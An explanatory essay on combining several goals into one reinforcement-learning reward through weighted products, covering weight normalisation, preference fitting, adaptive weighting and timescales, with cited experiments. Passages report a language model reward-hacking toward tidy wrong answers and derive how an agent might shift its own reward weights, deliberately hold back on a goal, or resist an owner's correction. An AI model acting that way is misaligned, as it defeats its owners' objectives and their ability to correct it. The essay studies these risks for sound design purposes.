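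The tuning also fitted rewards too closely to particular algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had abandoned a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. With the DDQN algorithm, one participant's abandoned reward led to about 138,000 fed steps over training, while the submitted one led to about 1,000. In a larger test, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them did the task. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.07 with the old one.

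The participants had an hour to work on one puzzle and set values for states instead of exponents, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often people would choose bad weights for a product. The problem is more general, though, because an agent's behaviour depends on the reward, the algorithm and the length of training. A designer who adjusts the weights until the behaviour looks right may be compensating for the other two. Knox and colleagues accept changing a reward after watching an agent if the behaviour has changed the designer's mind about what the task requires.

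### What normalising the weights changes

Comparisons between definite outcomes determine only the ratio of the weights. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have the same ratio as 3 and 2, and designers usually choose weights that sum to 1.

Multiplying every weight by a positive number *k* turns the product *R* into $R^k$. The larger of two products stays larger, so the ranking of definite outcomes and the exchange rates between goals don't change. The reward also stays between 0 and 1 whatever the weights sum to, because any positive power of a number in that range stays in it. Making the weights sum to one just keeps the reward on the same scale as the scores, however many goals there are.

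The total of the weights does matter once the agent maximises an average. Suppose one option scores 0.5 on both goals for certain, and a gamble has an equal chance of scoring 0.9 on both or 0.05 on both. With weights that sum to 1, the certain option gives a reward of 0.5 and the gamble averages 0.475. With weights that sum to 2, every product is squared. The certain option falls to 0.25, but the gamble falls only to 0.41, because squaring 0.9 still leaves 0.81 and the bad result already added little to the average. The agent switches to the gamble when the total passes about 1.11.

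A designer who sets the weights to 3 and 2 may therefore unintentionally train a robot that gambles. A smaller total makes the agent more cautious, and as the total approaches 0, the agent ranks gambles as it would under the logarithm of the product. The total can affect behavior even when outcomes are certain. If the agent adds up a reward from each step, a total of 2 makes alternating between excellent and terrible steps score higher than steady work at 0.5. A weighted sum avoids these effects because doubling its weights doubles every average, which doesn't change the agent's choice.

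Weights that sum to 1 are a reasonable default, since they make the agent neutral about risk when all the scores rise and fall together. The owner may not be neutral, and one more question can help set the total. If the owner is indifferent between a certain 0.5 on every goal and a coin toss between 1 and 0.1 on every goal, the weights should sum to about 0.78.

### Small weights and long lists of goals

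A goal with a weight of 0.05 and a score of 0.01 multiplies the reward by 0.01 to the power 0.05, which is 0.79. Near-total failure on that goal therefore lowers the reward by about 21%. This is a larger penalty than under a weighted sum, where the failure would lower the reward by at most 0.05, but it may be much smaller than a designer expects, because weighted products are known for penalizing neglected goals. Raising the score from 0.01 to 0.1, which is still low, recovers nearly half of the loss.

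With unequal weights, the minimum-fulfilment bound of El Mabsout and colleagues becomes $R^{1/w}$, so a reward of 0.8 guarantees a score of only about 0.01 on this goal. By the same bound, a reward of 0.8 guarantees a score of at least 0.5 only on a goal whose weight is at least log 0.8 / log 0.5, or about 0.32. Because normalised weights sum to one, at most three goals can have that guarantee.

Because the weights sum to one, the average weight shrinks as goals are added. Suppose all the weights are equal, one goal scores 0.1, and the others are fully met. The reward is 0.32 with two goals and 0.79 with ten. Adding eight goals doesn't change the exchange rate between the original two, because the ratio of their weights is the same, but neglecting one of them now lowers the reward by 21% instead of 68%.

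This dilution can change what the robot does, even if it always meets the new goals perfectly. Suppose speed is perfect and the robot must choose between a guaranteed care score of 0.4 and a coin toss between 1 and 0.1. With two equally weighted goals, the coin toss has the higher average reward, 0.66 against 0.63. If the designer adds eight goals that are always fully met and weights all ten equally, the guaranteed score has the higher average, 0.91 against 0.90. A designer who wants to protect care can fix its weight at 0.5 and divide the rest among the other goals.

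### Goals counted twice, and weights that do nothing

Some lists of goals contain the same goal under two names. Suppose the warehouse designer scores speed, the share of parcels that arrive intact, and gentle handling, and gives each a weight of one third. If the last two always have the same score, which we can call care, the reward is speed to the power 1/3 times care to the power 2/3. When effort is limited and each score is proportional to the effort spent on it, the robot puts two thirds of its effort into care. Normalising the weights doesn't fix this, because care still has twice the weight of speed.

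If two goals are exact duplicates, the designer can split one goal's weight between them. Grouping the two care measures together before combining them with speed has the same effect. Goals that only partly overlap are harder to handle. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs. Both penalties cover damage to the car, but only the collision penalty covers injuries and only the repair penalty covers ordinary wear. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and repair costs, then removing the repair costs because the repair penalty already includes them.

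The weight on a pass/fail term has no direct effect, because 0 and 1 raised to any positive power are still 0 and 1. Raising the weight on "no collision" from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore doesn't increase the penalty for a collision. But when the weights must sum to one, raising it leaves less weight for the other goals, which can change which behaviour earns the higher reward. Suppose a robot can score 0.5 on both speed and care with no risk, or 0.9 on both with a 20% chance of failing the pass/fail term. Taking the risk gives the higher average reward until the pass/fail term's weight passes about 0.62. Above that, speed and care have so little weight that scoring 0.9 instead of 0.5 no longer makes up for the risk. Raising the pass/fail weight without lowering the others would have changed nothing.

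A floor makes the weight matter again, because failure no longer scores exactly 0.

### Equal weights in the Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published a product with equal weights since 2010. Its Human Development Index scores countries on health, education and income, and until then it averaged the three scores. The formula in UNDP's *Technical Notes* (2025) is

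$$\text{HDI} = (I_{\text{health}} \times I_{\text{education}} \times I_{\text{income}})^{1/3}$$

UNDP still uses the index, and its *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) found that the world's value rose by only 0.001 in 2025. Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* (2026) explains that the index measures education by both the schooling adults have had and the schooling children can expect. These two measures share education's exponent of one third, so the index doesn't count schooling twice.

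Equal exponents look neutral. Martin Ravallion, an economist then at the World Bank, asked what they implied about the value of a year of life. The health score rises in a straight line with life expectancy, while the income score rises with the logarithm of income. Let *L* be the number of years by which life expectancy exceeds the level that scores 0, *Y* the average income, and $Y_0$ the income that scores 0. Losing a small part of *L* lowers the health score by the fraction Δ*L*/*L*. Gaining income raises the income score by the fraction (Δ*Y*/*Y*)/log(*Y*/$Y_0$). Setting the two equal gives the extra income that makes up for one year of life:

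$$\frac{Y \log(Y / Y_0)}{L}$$

In a poor country with an income 10% above $Y_0$ and a life expectancy 30 years above its zero point, an extra year of life expectancy is worth about 0.3% of annual income. In a rich country with an income 200 times $Y_0$ and a life expectancy 60 years above its zero point, it is worth about 9%. Under the old average, an extra year was worth the same percentage of income everywhere.

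Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, used 2008 data to calculate that the index valued a year of life at $0.51 in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest figure was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although the richest country's income was only 460 times the poorest's. A policy in Zimbabwe that raised annual income by 52 cents per person and cut life expectancy by a year would have increased the country's index score. The switch to a geometric mean lowered the value of a year in all but eight of 169 countries, because a product gives more weight to the lower score, which in nearly all countries was income rather than health. Ravallion's journal article, *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), finds that the index valued schooling too highly, at many times its economic return.

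Rodríguez (2010), UNDP's head of research, replied in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* that nobody should read these figures as the value of a life. He argued that the index measures capabilities, and that the large differences show only that extra income adds little to capabilities in rich countries. He defended the geometric mean because it makes an improvement count for more where a country has less. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, found this inconsistent, because a defender who rejects the old index for its constant trade-offs can't also call the new trade-offs irrelevant.

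Ravallion has the stronger argument, and it matters even more for a reward. A government can ignore the value the index implies for a year of life, but a trained agent will tend to make any trade that raises its reward.

It is less clear what UNDP should have done instead. Ravallion preferred another formula, the Chakravarty index, which also avoids constant trade-offs. According to *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, that index has more sensible trade-offs, but the Human Development Index ranks countries more sensibly. The old and new versions of the Human Development Index put countries in almost the same order, so comparing the rankings alone would not have revealed the 51-cent figure.

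The economist Sudhir Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, called Ravallion's criticism compelling. He also objected to a formula in which an extra year of life adds more to the index of a rich, educated country than to that of a poor one. Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, replied that a year lived in better conditions does add more to a person's life. That doesn't make saving lives in rich countries more urgent, because a global objective can give priority to the worst-off countries instead of maximising the sum of all countries' scores.

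Fleurbaey accepts that the index is sensitive near zero, but thinks critics exaggerate the problem. With education and income both at 0.5, a small gain in the health score raises the index by less than three times that gain unless health is below about 0.02. He too would set the zero of each score at the level where the other scores stop mattering. No formal schooling isn't such a level, since people who can't read may still live rich lives, so the zero for schooling should be a negative number of years.

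## Learning the weights, or changing them during training

One comparison gives a designer a rough ratio between two weights. With dozens of comparisons, a program can estimate the weights statistically and measure how consistent the comparisons are. Some researchers use a rule to change the weights while the agent trains. Letting the optimiser pick whichever weights give the highest reward would remove the trade-off the weights are meant to express.

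### Fitting weights to choices

Suppose the warehouse owner has chosen between many pairs of outcomes, A and B. Because log *R* is linear in the weights, the gap between two outcomes is

$$\log R_A - \log R_B = w_1 \log \frac{f_{1A}}{f_{1B}} + w_2 \log \frac{f_{2A}}{f_{2B}} + \dots$$

The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that people choose the better option more reliably when the gap is wider:

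$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\tau (\log R_A - \log R_B)}}$$

The owner chooses at random when τ is 0 and almost never picks the worse option when τ is very large. The model is a logistic regression with the log ratios as inputs and no constant term, so standard statistical software can fit it. Each goal gets a coefficient equal to τ*w*, and dividing each coefficient by the sum of all the coefficients gives the normalised weights. If the coefficients are 6 for speed and 4 for care, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the model predicts that the owner will choose the steady robot over the hasty one about 95% of the time.

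The choices don't reveal τ and the total of the weights separately. Coefficients of 6 and 4 could come from weights of 0.6 and 0.4 with τ = 10, or from weights of 3 and 2 with τ = 2. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) also multiplies the weights by a consistency parameter in its choice model for weighted sums. To learn the total, the designer has to ask about gambles.

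A comparison gives no information about the weights if A is better on every goal, because any positive weights predict that the owner will choose A. If two goals always rise and fall together in the examples, the data can't determine the weight of each. If an option scores 0 on some goal, the logarithm of that score is undefined, so the designer has to add a floor, whose size then affects the estimated weights.

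*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), on grading language models' answers, deals with the first problem by asking a person to compare only pairs in which each option is better on at least one criterion. Its method keeps every set of weights that fits the person's answers, rather than choosing one, and ranks a new pair only when all of those sets give the same ranking. The method assumes a weighted sum, but it would also work for a weighted product if the inputs were log scores.

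The number of questions needn't be large. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026), which learns linear weights for allocating donor hearts, proves that estimating the weights of *d* goals to within an error ε takes at least on the order of *d* log(1/ε) comparisons. It also notes that people's answers may be noisier when two options are nearly equal. Yet these comparisons would narrow down the weights fastest if people answered them perfectly.

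Demonstrations can reveal weights too. If someone who does the robot's job by hand gives 70% of their effort to speed, and each score is proportional to the effort spent on it, then a product with a weight of 0.7 on speed explains the split. A weighted sum could explain it only if other splits scored equally well. This inference assumes that the person was maximising a product. Peschl (2021), in *Aligning AI with Human Norms*, points out that inferring a reward from behaviour is an ill-posed problem with many solutions, some of them trivial. For instance, a reward of 0 for everything is consistent with any behaviour.

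### When the owner was really adding

Suppose the owner values the sum of speed and care, weighted equally, but the designer fits a weighted product to the owner's answers. Near scores of (0.8, 0.4), the owner will trade one unit of speed for one of care. A product matches that trade only if speed's weight is twice care's, so the fit gives speed about 0.67 of the total weight. If the designer had asked about days near (0.4, 0.8) instead, the fit would have given speed about 0.33, so the fitted weights depend on which questions the designer asks.

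The error matters when the robot leaves the region the questions covered. The owner prefers (1, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5), valuing them at 0.55 and 0.5. The product fitted near (0.8, 0.4) gives them 0.46 and 0.5, which reverses the ranking. A designer can check for this by fitting the weights separately to two groups of questions, one where speed scores higher and one where care does. If the two sets of weights differ by more than noise would explain, the formula is wrong.

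The opposite mistake, fitting a sum to ratings from people who multiply, is probably more common. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) studies evaluators who score several criteria and then give an overall rating. It cites a survey of 83 papers that used linear models, only 15 of which directly checked that a linear model was suitable. In the paper's simulations, linear regression did much worse than the paper's method when the evaluators' real rule was a product or a minimum.

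Kitch and Shah's method assumes only that raising a criterion's score never lowers the overall rating. It penalises departures from a linear fit and sets the size of the penalty by testing predictions on held-out data. When the true rule was a sum, the method did about as well as linear regression. On Tripadvisor hotel ratings, it cut the reducible error (the part a better model could remove) by up to 69%, although this gain was modest compared with the noise in the ratings. Kitch and Shah also prove that a linear fit can rank two criteria in the wrong order of importance if the examples are unevenly spread.

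A less flexible option is to estimate the exponent of a power mean along with the weights, so that the sum, the product and (in the limit) the minimum are all candidates. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) tried a range of exponents, fitted the weights for each one, and kept the combination that best explained the choices. They tested this on simulated choices about food donations, using realistic models of what 18 stakeholders wanted. The estimated weights got closer to the true ones with more choices and less noise. The exponent was harder to recover when its true value was −1.62 than when it was 1.62, perhaps because changing a negative exponent affects the predicted choices less.

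Other recent work learns different non-linear trade-offs. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025) uses pairwise choices to learn the weights in a Chebyshev rule, which scores each option by its largest weighted shortfall. *ParetoChat* (2026), a language-model interface for choosing among trade-offs, had to find the options that a simulated user preferred without access to the user's formula. The hidden formulas included a weighted sum and a penalty on the squared distance from perfect scores. None of these studies fitted a product to the choices of real people.

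### MORAL: learning weights while the agent trains

*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) combines demonstrations and choices. It first learns a separate reward function from each demonstrator, then learns the weights for a sum of those functions and any reward the designer wrote by hand.

Peschl and colleagues start with a probability distribution over possible weights. They train the agent on the average weights for a while, ask an expert which of two examples of the agent's behaviour is better, and use the answer to update the distribution with the Bradley–Terry model. They pick pairs for which either answer would rule out many of the remaining weights. If the reward functions have very large values, a single answer can rule out too many weights, so they rescale each function first.

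In one test of MORAL, an agent had 75 steps on a small grid to rescue six people and spend time at a fire extinguisher. A program played the expert, preferring whichever example saved more people and using time at the extinguisher to break ties. After 25 questions, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. After 1,000 questions, a standard method that learns a single reward from comparisons saved 5.62 people and spent about 12 steps there. MORAL had an advantage in this comparison because it also had 50 demonstrations of rescuing people and a ready-made reward for fighting the fire.

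In a second test, with parcels to deliver, people to help and tiles to clean, making 10% of the answers random sharply increased the gap between the agent's priorities and the expert's. Even so, well-chosen questions with 30% random answers worked slightly better than randomly chosen questions with perfect answers.

A product version of MORAL would use the logarithms of the scores as inputs. But reward functions learned from demonstrations can be negative, so the designer would first have to choose a zero point for each.

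### A rising total and falling accuracy

Weights can also change during training without anyone's preferences changing. The reason to change them is that an agent may learn the easy goals first and then neglect the hard ones. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) recorded a clear case of this neglect in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*.

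They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, on 10,000 mathematics problems. An answer could earn up to 1 point each for accuracy, correct format and acceptable length, and the reward was the unweighted sum. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each problem (here, eight) and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Format and length together must have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. The model had learned to write short, correctly formatted, wrong answers. Such an answer earns 2 points, one more than a correct answer that fails on format and length. Once nearly every answer in a group is wrong, comparing them gives little signal about accuracy, so the model has trouble recovering.

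A product with accuracy as a pass/fail term would have scored those tidy wrong answers 0. Its average can't exceed the fraction of correct answers, so it would have been at most 0.09 at step 40. Training on a product might still have failed, because a model that rarely answers correctly would rarely have earned any reward.

Yuan and colleagues kept the sum and changed its weights. Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), gives each of *K* goals the weight

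$$w_i = K \frac{S_i V_i P_i}{S_1 V_1 P_1 + \dots + S_K V_K P_K}$$

where the three signals come from running averages of the scores:

- $S_i = \ln(1 + e^{5(\bar{\mu} - \mu_i)})$ is large when the goal's average score $\mu_i$ is below the average for all goals, $\bar{\mu}$.
- $V_i = 1 + \sigma_i / \mu_i$ is large when the goal's scores vary a lot relative to their average ($\sigma_i$ is their standard deviation).
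- $P_i = \ln(1 + e^{-5\Delta_i})$ is large when the latest change in the average, $\Delta_i$, is small or negative.

Suppose accuracy averages 0.09 and the other two goals average 0.94, roughly as they did at step 40. The first signal alone would give accuracy a weight of 2.61 and the other goals 0.20 each. A tidy but wrong answer would then receive a reward of 0.39, and a correct but untidy one would receive 2.61.

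The table gives average percentages on three sets of test problems. DRBO is an earlier method with two versions, one favouring the goals improving fastest and the other favouring those with low scores. The last column is the equal-weight geometric mean of the three scores.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 43.2 |
| Equal and fixed | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 69.3 |
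| DRBO, fastest-improving goals | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 77.6 |
| DRBO, low-scoring goals | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 74.2 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.6 |

Training with equal weights made the model worse at mathematics. Training with AMRP improved its mathematics score by only about 5 points, and left its format and length scores about 24 points lower than equal weights did. Yuan and colleagues explain that harder problems need longer answers, which can hit the length limit before the model writes the closing tags. Whether AMRP did best depends on the weight given to accuracy. In a weighted product of these averages, AMRP beats equal weights only if that weight is above about 0.38, and beats the better version of DRBO only if it is above about 0.65.

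This loss didn't occur on every model. With DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, AMRP raised accuracy from 15.9% under equal weights to 18.6% and lowered the format and length scores by less than 1 point. In question answering with citations, it raised the average of correctness and citation quality from 51.0 to 59.1 on Qwen and from 59.2 to 75.6 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The gains were only about half a point in open-ended conversation, where the scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence mostly improved together.

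Fixed weights weren't the only cause of the collapse. With the same equal weights on Qwen, accuracy was 54.3% under PPO and 52.5% under GDPO, a variant of GRPO that standardises each goal's scores before adding them. AMRP raised these figures to 57.8% and 57.2%, gains of 3.5 and 4.7 points, compared with 23 under GRPO. Keeping the weights fixed but giving accuracy twice the weight of every other goal also raised GRPO's accuracy, to 45.9%. Yuan and colleagues report no other fixed weights for this task, so an even higher weight on accuracy might have closed more of the gap.

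AMRP multiplies its three signals, so a goal gets a very high weight only when several of them are high. Adding the signals instead gave 57.6% accuracy, and dropping any one of them gave between 56% and 57%. This is modest evidence for using multiplication to compute the weights, but not for using it in the reward itself.

### Discounting goals that are nearly met

A simpler rule looks only at how much room for improvement a goal has left. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, multiply each goal's weight by

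$$(1 - s)^\gamma$$

where *s* is the goal's average score in the current batch of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ sets the strength of the discount. With γ = 0.75, a correctness average of 0.3 gives a factor of 0.77, and a length average of 0.95 gives 0.11. Correctness then counts about seven times as much. At the same scores, the slopes of an equal-weight product would favour correctness by a factor of about 3.

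The discount can determine whether training reinforces or discourages an answer. Suppose a short, wrong answer's length score is twice as far above its group's average as its correctness score is below average. With the averages given above, training reinforces the answer if γ is below about 0.26 and discourages it if γ is higher.

Wang and colleagues compared their method with GDPO on five mathematics benchmarks in each of three set-ups, and their method was more accurate in 12 of the 15 comparisons. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 16.5% with their method and 11.5% with GDPO. In 10 of the 15 comparisons, slightly more of their method's answers ran over the length limit, though never more than 1.7%. Each set-up had only one training run. In a separate test with repeated runs, a model trained with γ = 0.75 averaged 49.9% accuracy, compared with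 42.6% under GDPO and 47.8% before training. Training mostly made the model's answers shorter, reducing their average length from 2,212 tokens (word fragments) to 856.

Both this rule and AMRP react to measured averages, so measurement errors can skew them. If a bug sets some length scores to 0, length appears to need more work even though the answers haven't changed. When Wang and colleagues corrupted 30% of the length scores in this way, correctness fell by 2.1 points with γ = 0.75, by 5.9 points under GDPO, and by 10.2 points under a method that sets weights by how much the scores vary. The 10.2-point drop erased nearly all of that method's gain from training.

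A product also shifts its emphasis towards neglected goals, but its formula stays fixed, so rewards from different stages of training remain comparable. Under AMRP, the same answer can earn 2 points at one stage and 0.39 at a later one. The product keeps some incentive to maintain a goal that is fully met, whereas Wang and colleagues' discount removes it when *s* reaches 1.

### Changing a product's exponents each round

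Liu and May (2024), in *Style Transfer with Multi-iteration Preference Optimization*, adjust the exponents of an actual product. Their system, STAMP, rewrites text in another style, such as Shakespeare's, and its reward is

$$R = \text{style}^\alpha \times \text{meaning}^\beta \times \text{fluency}^\gamma$$

In each round, the model writes several versions of a text and is trained to prefer the one with the highest reward to the one with the lowest. The preferred version can still be worse on one goal. Suppose one version scores 0.9 for style and 0.6 for meaning, another scores 0.3 and 0.8, and both are equally fluent. With exponents of 1, the first wins by 0.54 to 0.24, and training on this pair pushes the model toward lower meaning scores. If the exponent on meaning is raised to 4, the second version wins narrowly.

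Liu and May count these reversals for each goal and reset the exponents every round. They choose whole numbers, up to a cap, so that style has the fewest reversals and fluency the most. The exponents don't sum to 1, but this doesn't matter because the system uses the reward only to find the best and worst versions.

On a collection of 11 styles, STAMP scored 0.474 on the plain product of the three scores, compared with 0.395 for the best earlier system, but STAMP's writing was less fluent. A version with every exponent fixed at 1 scored slightly higher than STAMP, as expected, because its training rewarded exactly that product, but it preserved meaning much less well. Adjusting the exponents helped little on the easier task of switching between formal and informal English, where good scores on all three goals were already common.

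Other evidence suggests that weights sometimes matter less than the criteria and grades they are applied to. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) compared ways of combining a language model's grades on a list of criteria. With the criteria and grades fixed, neither of the changes it tested to weighting and grouping gave a consistent improvement. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that criteria with equal weights can have unequal influence, because an automated grader may separate good answers from bad ones more widely on some criteria than on others. For example, when the reward *R* is a product of equally weighted scores, and good and bad answers score 0.9 and 0.1 on one criterion and 0.9 and 0.6 on another, the first criterion has over five times the effect on log *R*.

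### Letting the reward choose its own weights

AMRP and STAMP use separate rules to set the weights. It might seem simpler to treat the weights as more numbers to optimise, and let training adjust them to raise the reward. The result is easy to derive. Suppose three goals score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. With equal weights, the product is 0.42. Moving a small amount of weight δ from goal *j* to goal *i* changes log *R* by

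$$\delta (\log f_i - \log f_j)$$

which is positive whenever goal *i* has the higher score. The reward therefore keeps rising until all the weight is on the goal that scores 0.9, and *R* = 0.9. The agent has more than doubled its reward without changing its behaviour. A weighted sum collapses in the same way, from 0.5 to 0.9. So does any power mean with a finite exponent, because, as Pardeshi and colleagues note, a power mean always lies between the lowest and highest scores.

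If the weights don't have to sum to 1, the product fails more completely, because setting every weight to 0 gives the agent a perfect reward whatever it does.

The collapse gets worse when the agent's behaviour can change too. As a goal loses weight, the agent gains less by working on it, so the goal's score falls, and removing still more of its weight then increases the reward. The agent ends up pursuing whichever goal it can score highest on, even if the owner cares little about that goal. A minimum weight limits the damage. If every weight must be at least 0.1, the best choice for the three scores above is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives a reward of 0.71.

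An adversary who chose the weights to minimise the reward would instead put all the weight on the goal that scores 0.2. The agent could then raise its reward only by improving its worst score, so it would be maximising the minimum. AMRP also moves weight toward that goal, but stops well short of putting all of it there.

An agent that can influence its weights may therefore have a reason to do so, depending on which weights are used to score the result. Suppose it could shift all the weight to the first goal, raise that goal's score to 1 and let the other two scores fall to 0.01. The reward would be 1 under the new weights but 0.05 under the original equal weights. An agent that learns from rewards computed with the new weights has an incentive to make the change, while one that judges its future by the original weights has an incentive to prevent it and might also resist a correction that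 its owner wanted.

This is a derivation, and none of the experiments above showed it happening. In Yuan and colleagues' failed run, the weights were fixed and only the model's behaviour collapsed. In the other systems, the weights came from outside rules or an expert's answers. The agents still had some indirect influence on the weights, because the expert in MORAL is asked about examples of the agent's own behaviour, and AMRP uses the model's own scores. An agent could in principle hold back on an easy goal to increase that goal's weight, then collect the larger reward. GRPO does little to encourage this, because it compares answers scored with the same weights and gives no credit for an answer's effect on later ones.

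One MORAL experiment suggests a way to limit the harm bad weights can do. Peschl and colleagues had the simulated expert always prefer the example in which the agent broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because both demonstrators had avoided them and no mixture of the two learned rewards favoured breaking them. This protection depended on every component including the requirement to avoid breaking vases. A designer who gives vases their own adjustable weight loses this protection, because that weight could fall to 0.

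## Whether to multiply at each step, over an episode, or over averages

After setting the scores and weights, the designer has to decide when to multiply, because a robot gets a new set of scores at every step. The designer can multiply each set as it arrives, average each goal's scores over an episode and then multiply, or average over many episodes before multiplying. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) compares these options. The choice can change which policy is favoured under a product, but not under a weighted sum.

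Write $f_{1,t}$ for the score on goal 1 at step *t*, $F_1$ for that goal's average score over one episode, and E for an average over many episodes. With two goals, the objectives are:

- The *per-step product*, $E[\text{average over } t \text{ of } f_{1,t}^{w_1} f_{2,t}^{w_2}]$, which researchers call the return of scalarised rewards.
- The *per-episode product*, $E[F_1^{w_1} F_2^{w_2}]$, or expected scalarised return.
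- The *product of averages*, $E[F_1]^{w_1} \times E[F_2]^{w_2}$, or scalarised expected return.

Here is how they score three policies when the weights are equal:

| Policy | Per-step product | Per-episode product | Product of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) at every step | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tosses a coin before each episode, then stays at (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
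| Stays at (0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The alternating policy scores 0 at every step because it always neglects one goal completely, yet each goal averages 0.5 over the episode. With normalised weights, the figures never fall from left to right, because averaging evens out the scores before they are multiplied and so reduces the penalty for imbalance. If the weights sum to more than 1, the order can reverse, and the agent also becomes more willing to gamble.

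### When each verdict is right

The per-step product suits goals that a robot has to meet at the same moment. A warehouse robot that races about dropping parcels, then stands still holding one gently, has been fast and careful at different times but has never done its job. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car hitting things. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, so many light bumps don't carry the same risk as one hard crash, and the formula has to apply to each impact separately.

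The per-episode product suits goals that can take turns, as long as every episode turns out well. Fan and colleagues describe an assistant that shops for a household whose members like different desserts. It can't please everyone every week, but it can remember whose favourite it bought last time. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends scoring each episode separately when the user's benefit comes from a single run, and scoring the averages when it comes from many. Medical treatment is a single run. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) points out that a patient weighing a cure against side effects cares about their own outcome, not the average. A company that processes thousands of videos a day may care only about average power use and delay.

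Fan and colleagues chose the per-episode product because of an example like the coin toss in the table. One policy gives two users (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always gives each user slightly less than 0.5. The product of the averages ranks the coin toss first, although in every episode one of the users gets nothing. The average of the products gives the coin toss 0 and ranks it last. Which ranking is better depends on whether the same users return. If the same two people come back every day, each gets served half the time and may have little to complain about, but if two new people come each day, one of them always leaves with nothing.

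*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives a taxi example in which the three objectives lead to different results. The taxi starts in neighbourhood A with three time slots left. It can give three rides in A (totals of 3 and 0), one ride in A and one in B with a slot spent driving between them (1 and 1), or two rides in B (0 and 2). The per-step product is always 0 because the taxi never serves both neighbourhoods in the same slot, so an agent trained on it would learn nothing. The per-episode product is highest for one ride in each neighbourhood. The product of averages is higher for a coin toss between three rides in A and two in B, which averages 1.5 rides in A and 1 in B and has a geometric mean of 1.22 instead of 1. The coin toss scores higher because the taxi doesn't spend a slot driving when it stays in A.

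Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, saw the same difference when they trained a taxi to serve two groups of passengers. Trained on the per-episode objective, the taxi served both groups in each of 100 episodes. When it was trained on the averages, it served only one group per episode, and the group varied between episodes. In one test, both versions were in the same position and had served the first group three times. The per-episode version switched to the second group, while the other kept serving the first. In a maze with three goal regions, training on averages gave higher average returns but a much wider spread between episodes.

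Some tasks need more than one timescale. Mertens and colleagues simulated an employer who assigns three workers each day for a month to three jobs that expose them to toxic substances. A worker can be harmed by one heavy dose, a high monthly total or a high long-run average, so the researchers trained a separate scheduler on each measure. The scheduler trained on monthly totals rotated the workers and kept all three near the monthly limit, but sometimes exceeded the daily limit. The scheduler trained on daily doses rarely changed anyone's job. The scheduler trained on long-run averages protected the two experienced workers at the novice's expense.

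Mertens and colleagues then multiplied the three measures, as a logical "and" across timescales, and the novice ended up on the worst job even more often. They suggest that the agent raised one or two of the measures and neglected the rest. A likelier reason is that each measure was a sum over the workers, so all three could stay fairly high while one worker's contribution fell to zero. A product protects only the quantities it multiplies, so to protect each worker, the employer would have to multiply the workers' scores. This was a small demonstration with three training runs per method, but the mistake would be easy to repeat on a larger scale.

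### No ordinary reward reproduces a product of averages

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that no ordinary per-step reward can rank policies the same way a product of averages does. An ordinary reward is a single number that depends only on the current situation and action, and that the agent adds up over time. More generally, they show that if an ordinary reward ranks every policy in the same order as a rule based on expected returns on several goals, then some weighted sum of the goals' rewards also gives that order.

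Under an ordinary reward, tossing a coin to choose between two policies earns the average of their returns, so the coin toss can't beat both of them. Under the product of averages, it can. A policy that stays at (1, 0) scores 0, as does one that stays at (0, 1), but a coin toss between them scores 0.5.

The general proof describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The expected return under any ordinary reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation, so it is a linear function of the frequencies. If an ordinary reward reproduces the ranking, two policies with the same expected return on every goal must tie under that reward. Skalse and Abate show that the policies fill enough of the space of frequencies for this to hold throughout it. A linear function that stays constant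 whenever several other linear functions do must be a weighted sum of them, so the reward's expected return is a weighted sum of the goals' expected returns.

The theorem also rules out the minimum, strict priority and a constraint, except in degenerate cases such as a constraint that every policy satisfies.

For any single policy that uses neither memory nor chance, some ordinary reward still makes that policy the best, but the designer would need to know the policy to write the reward. Skalse and Abate consider the whole ranking of policies because training on a complex task seldom finds the best one, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

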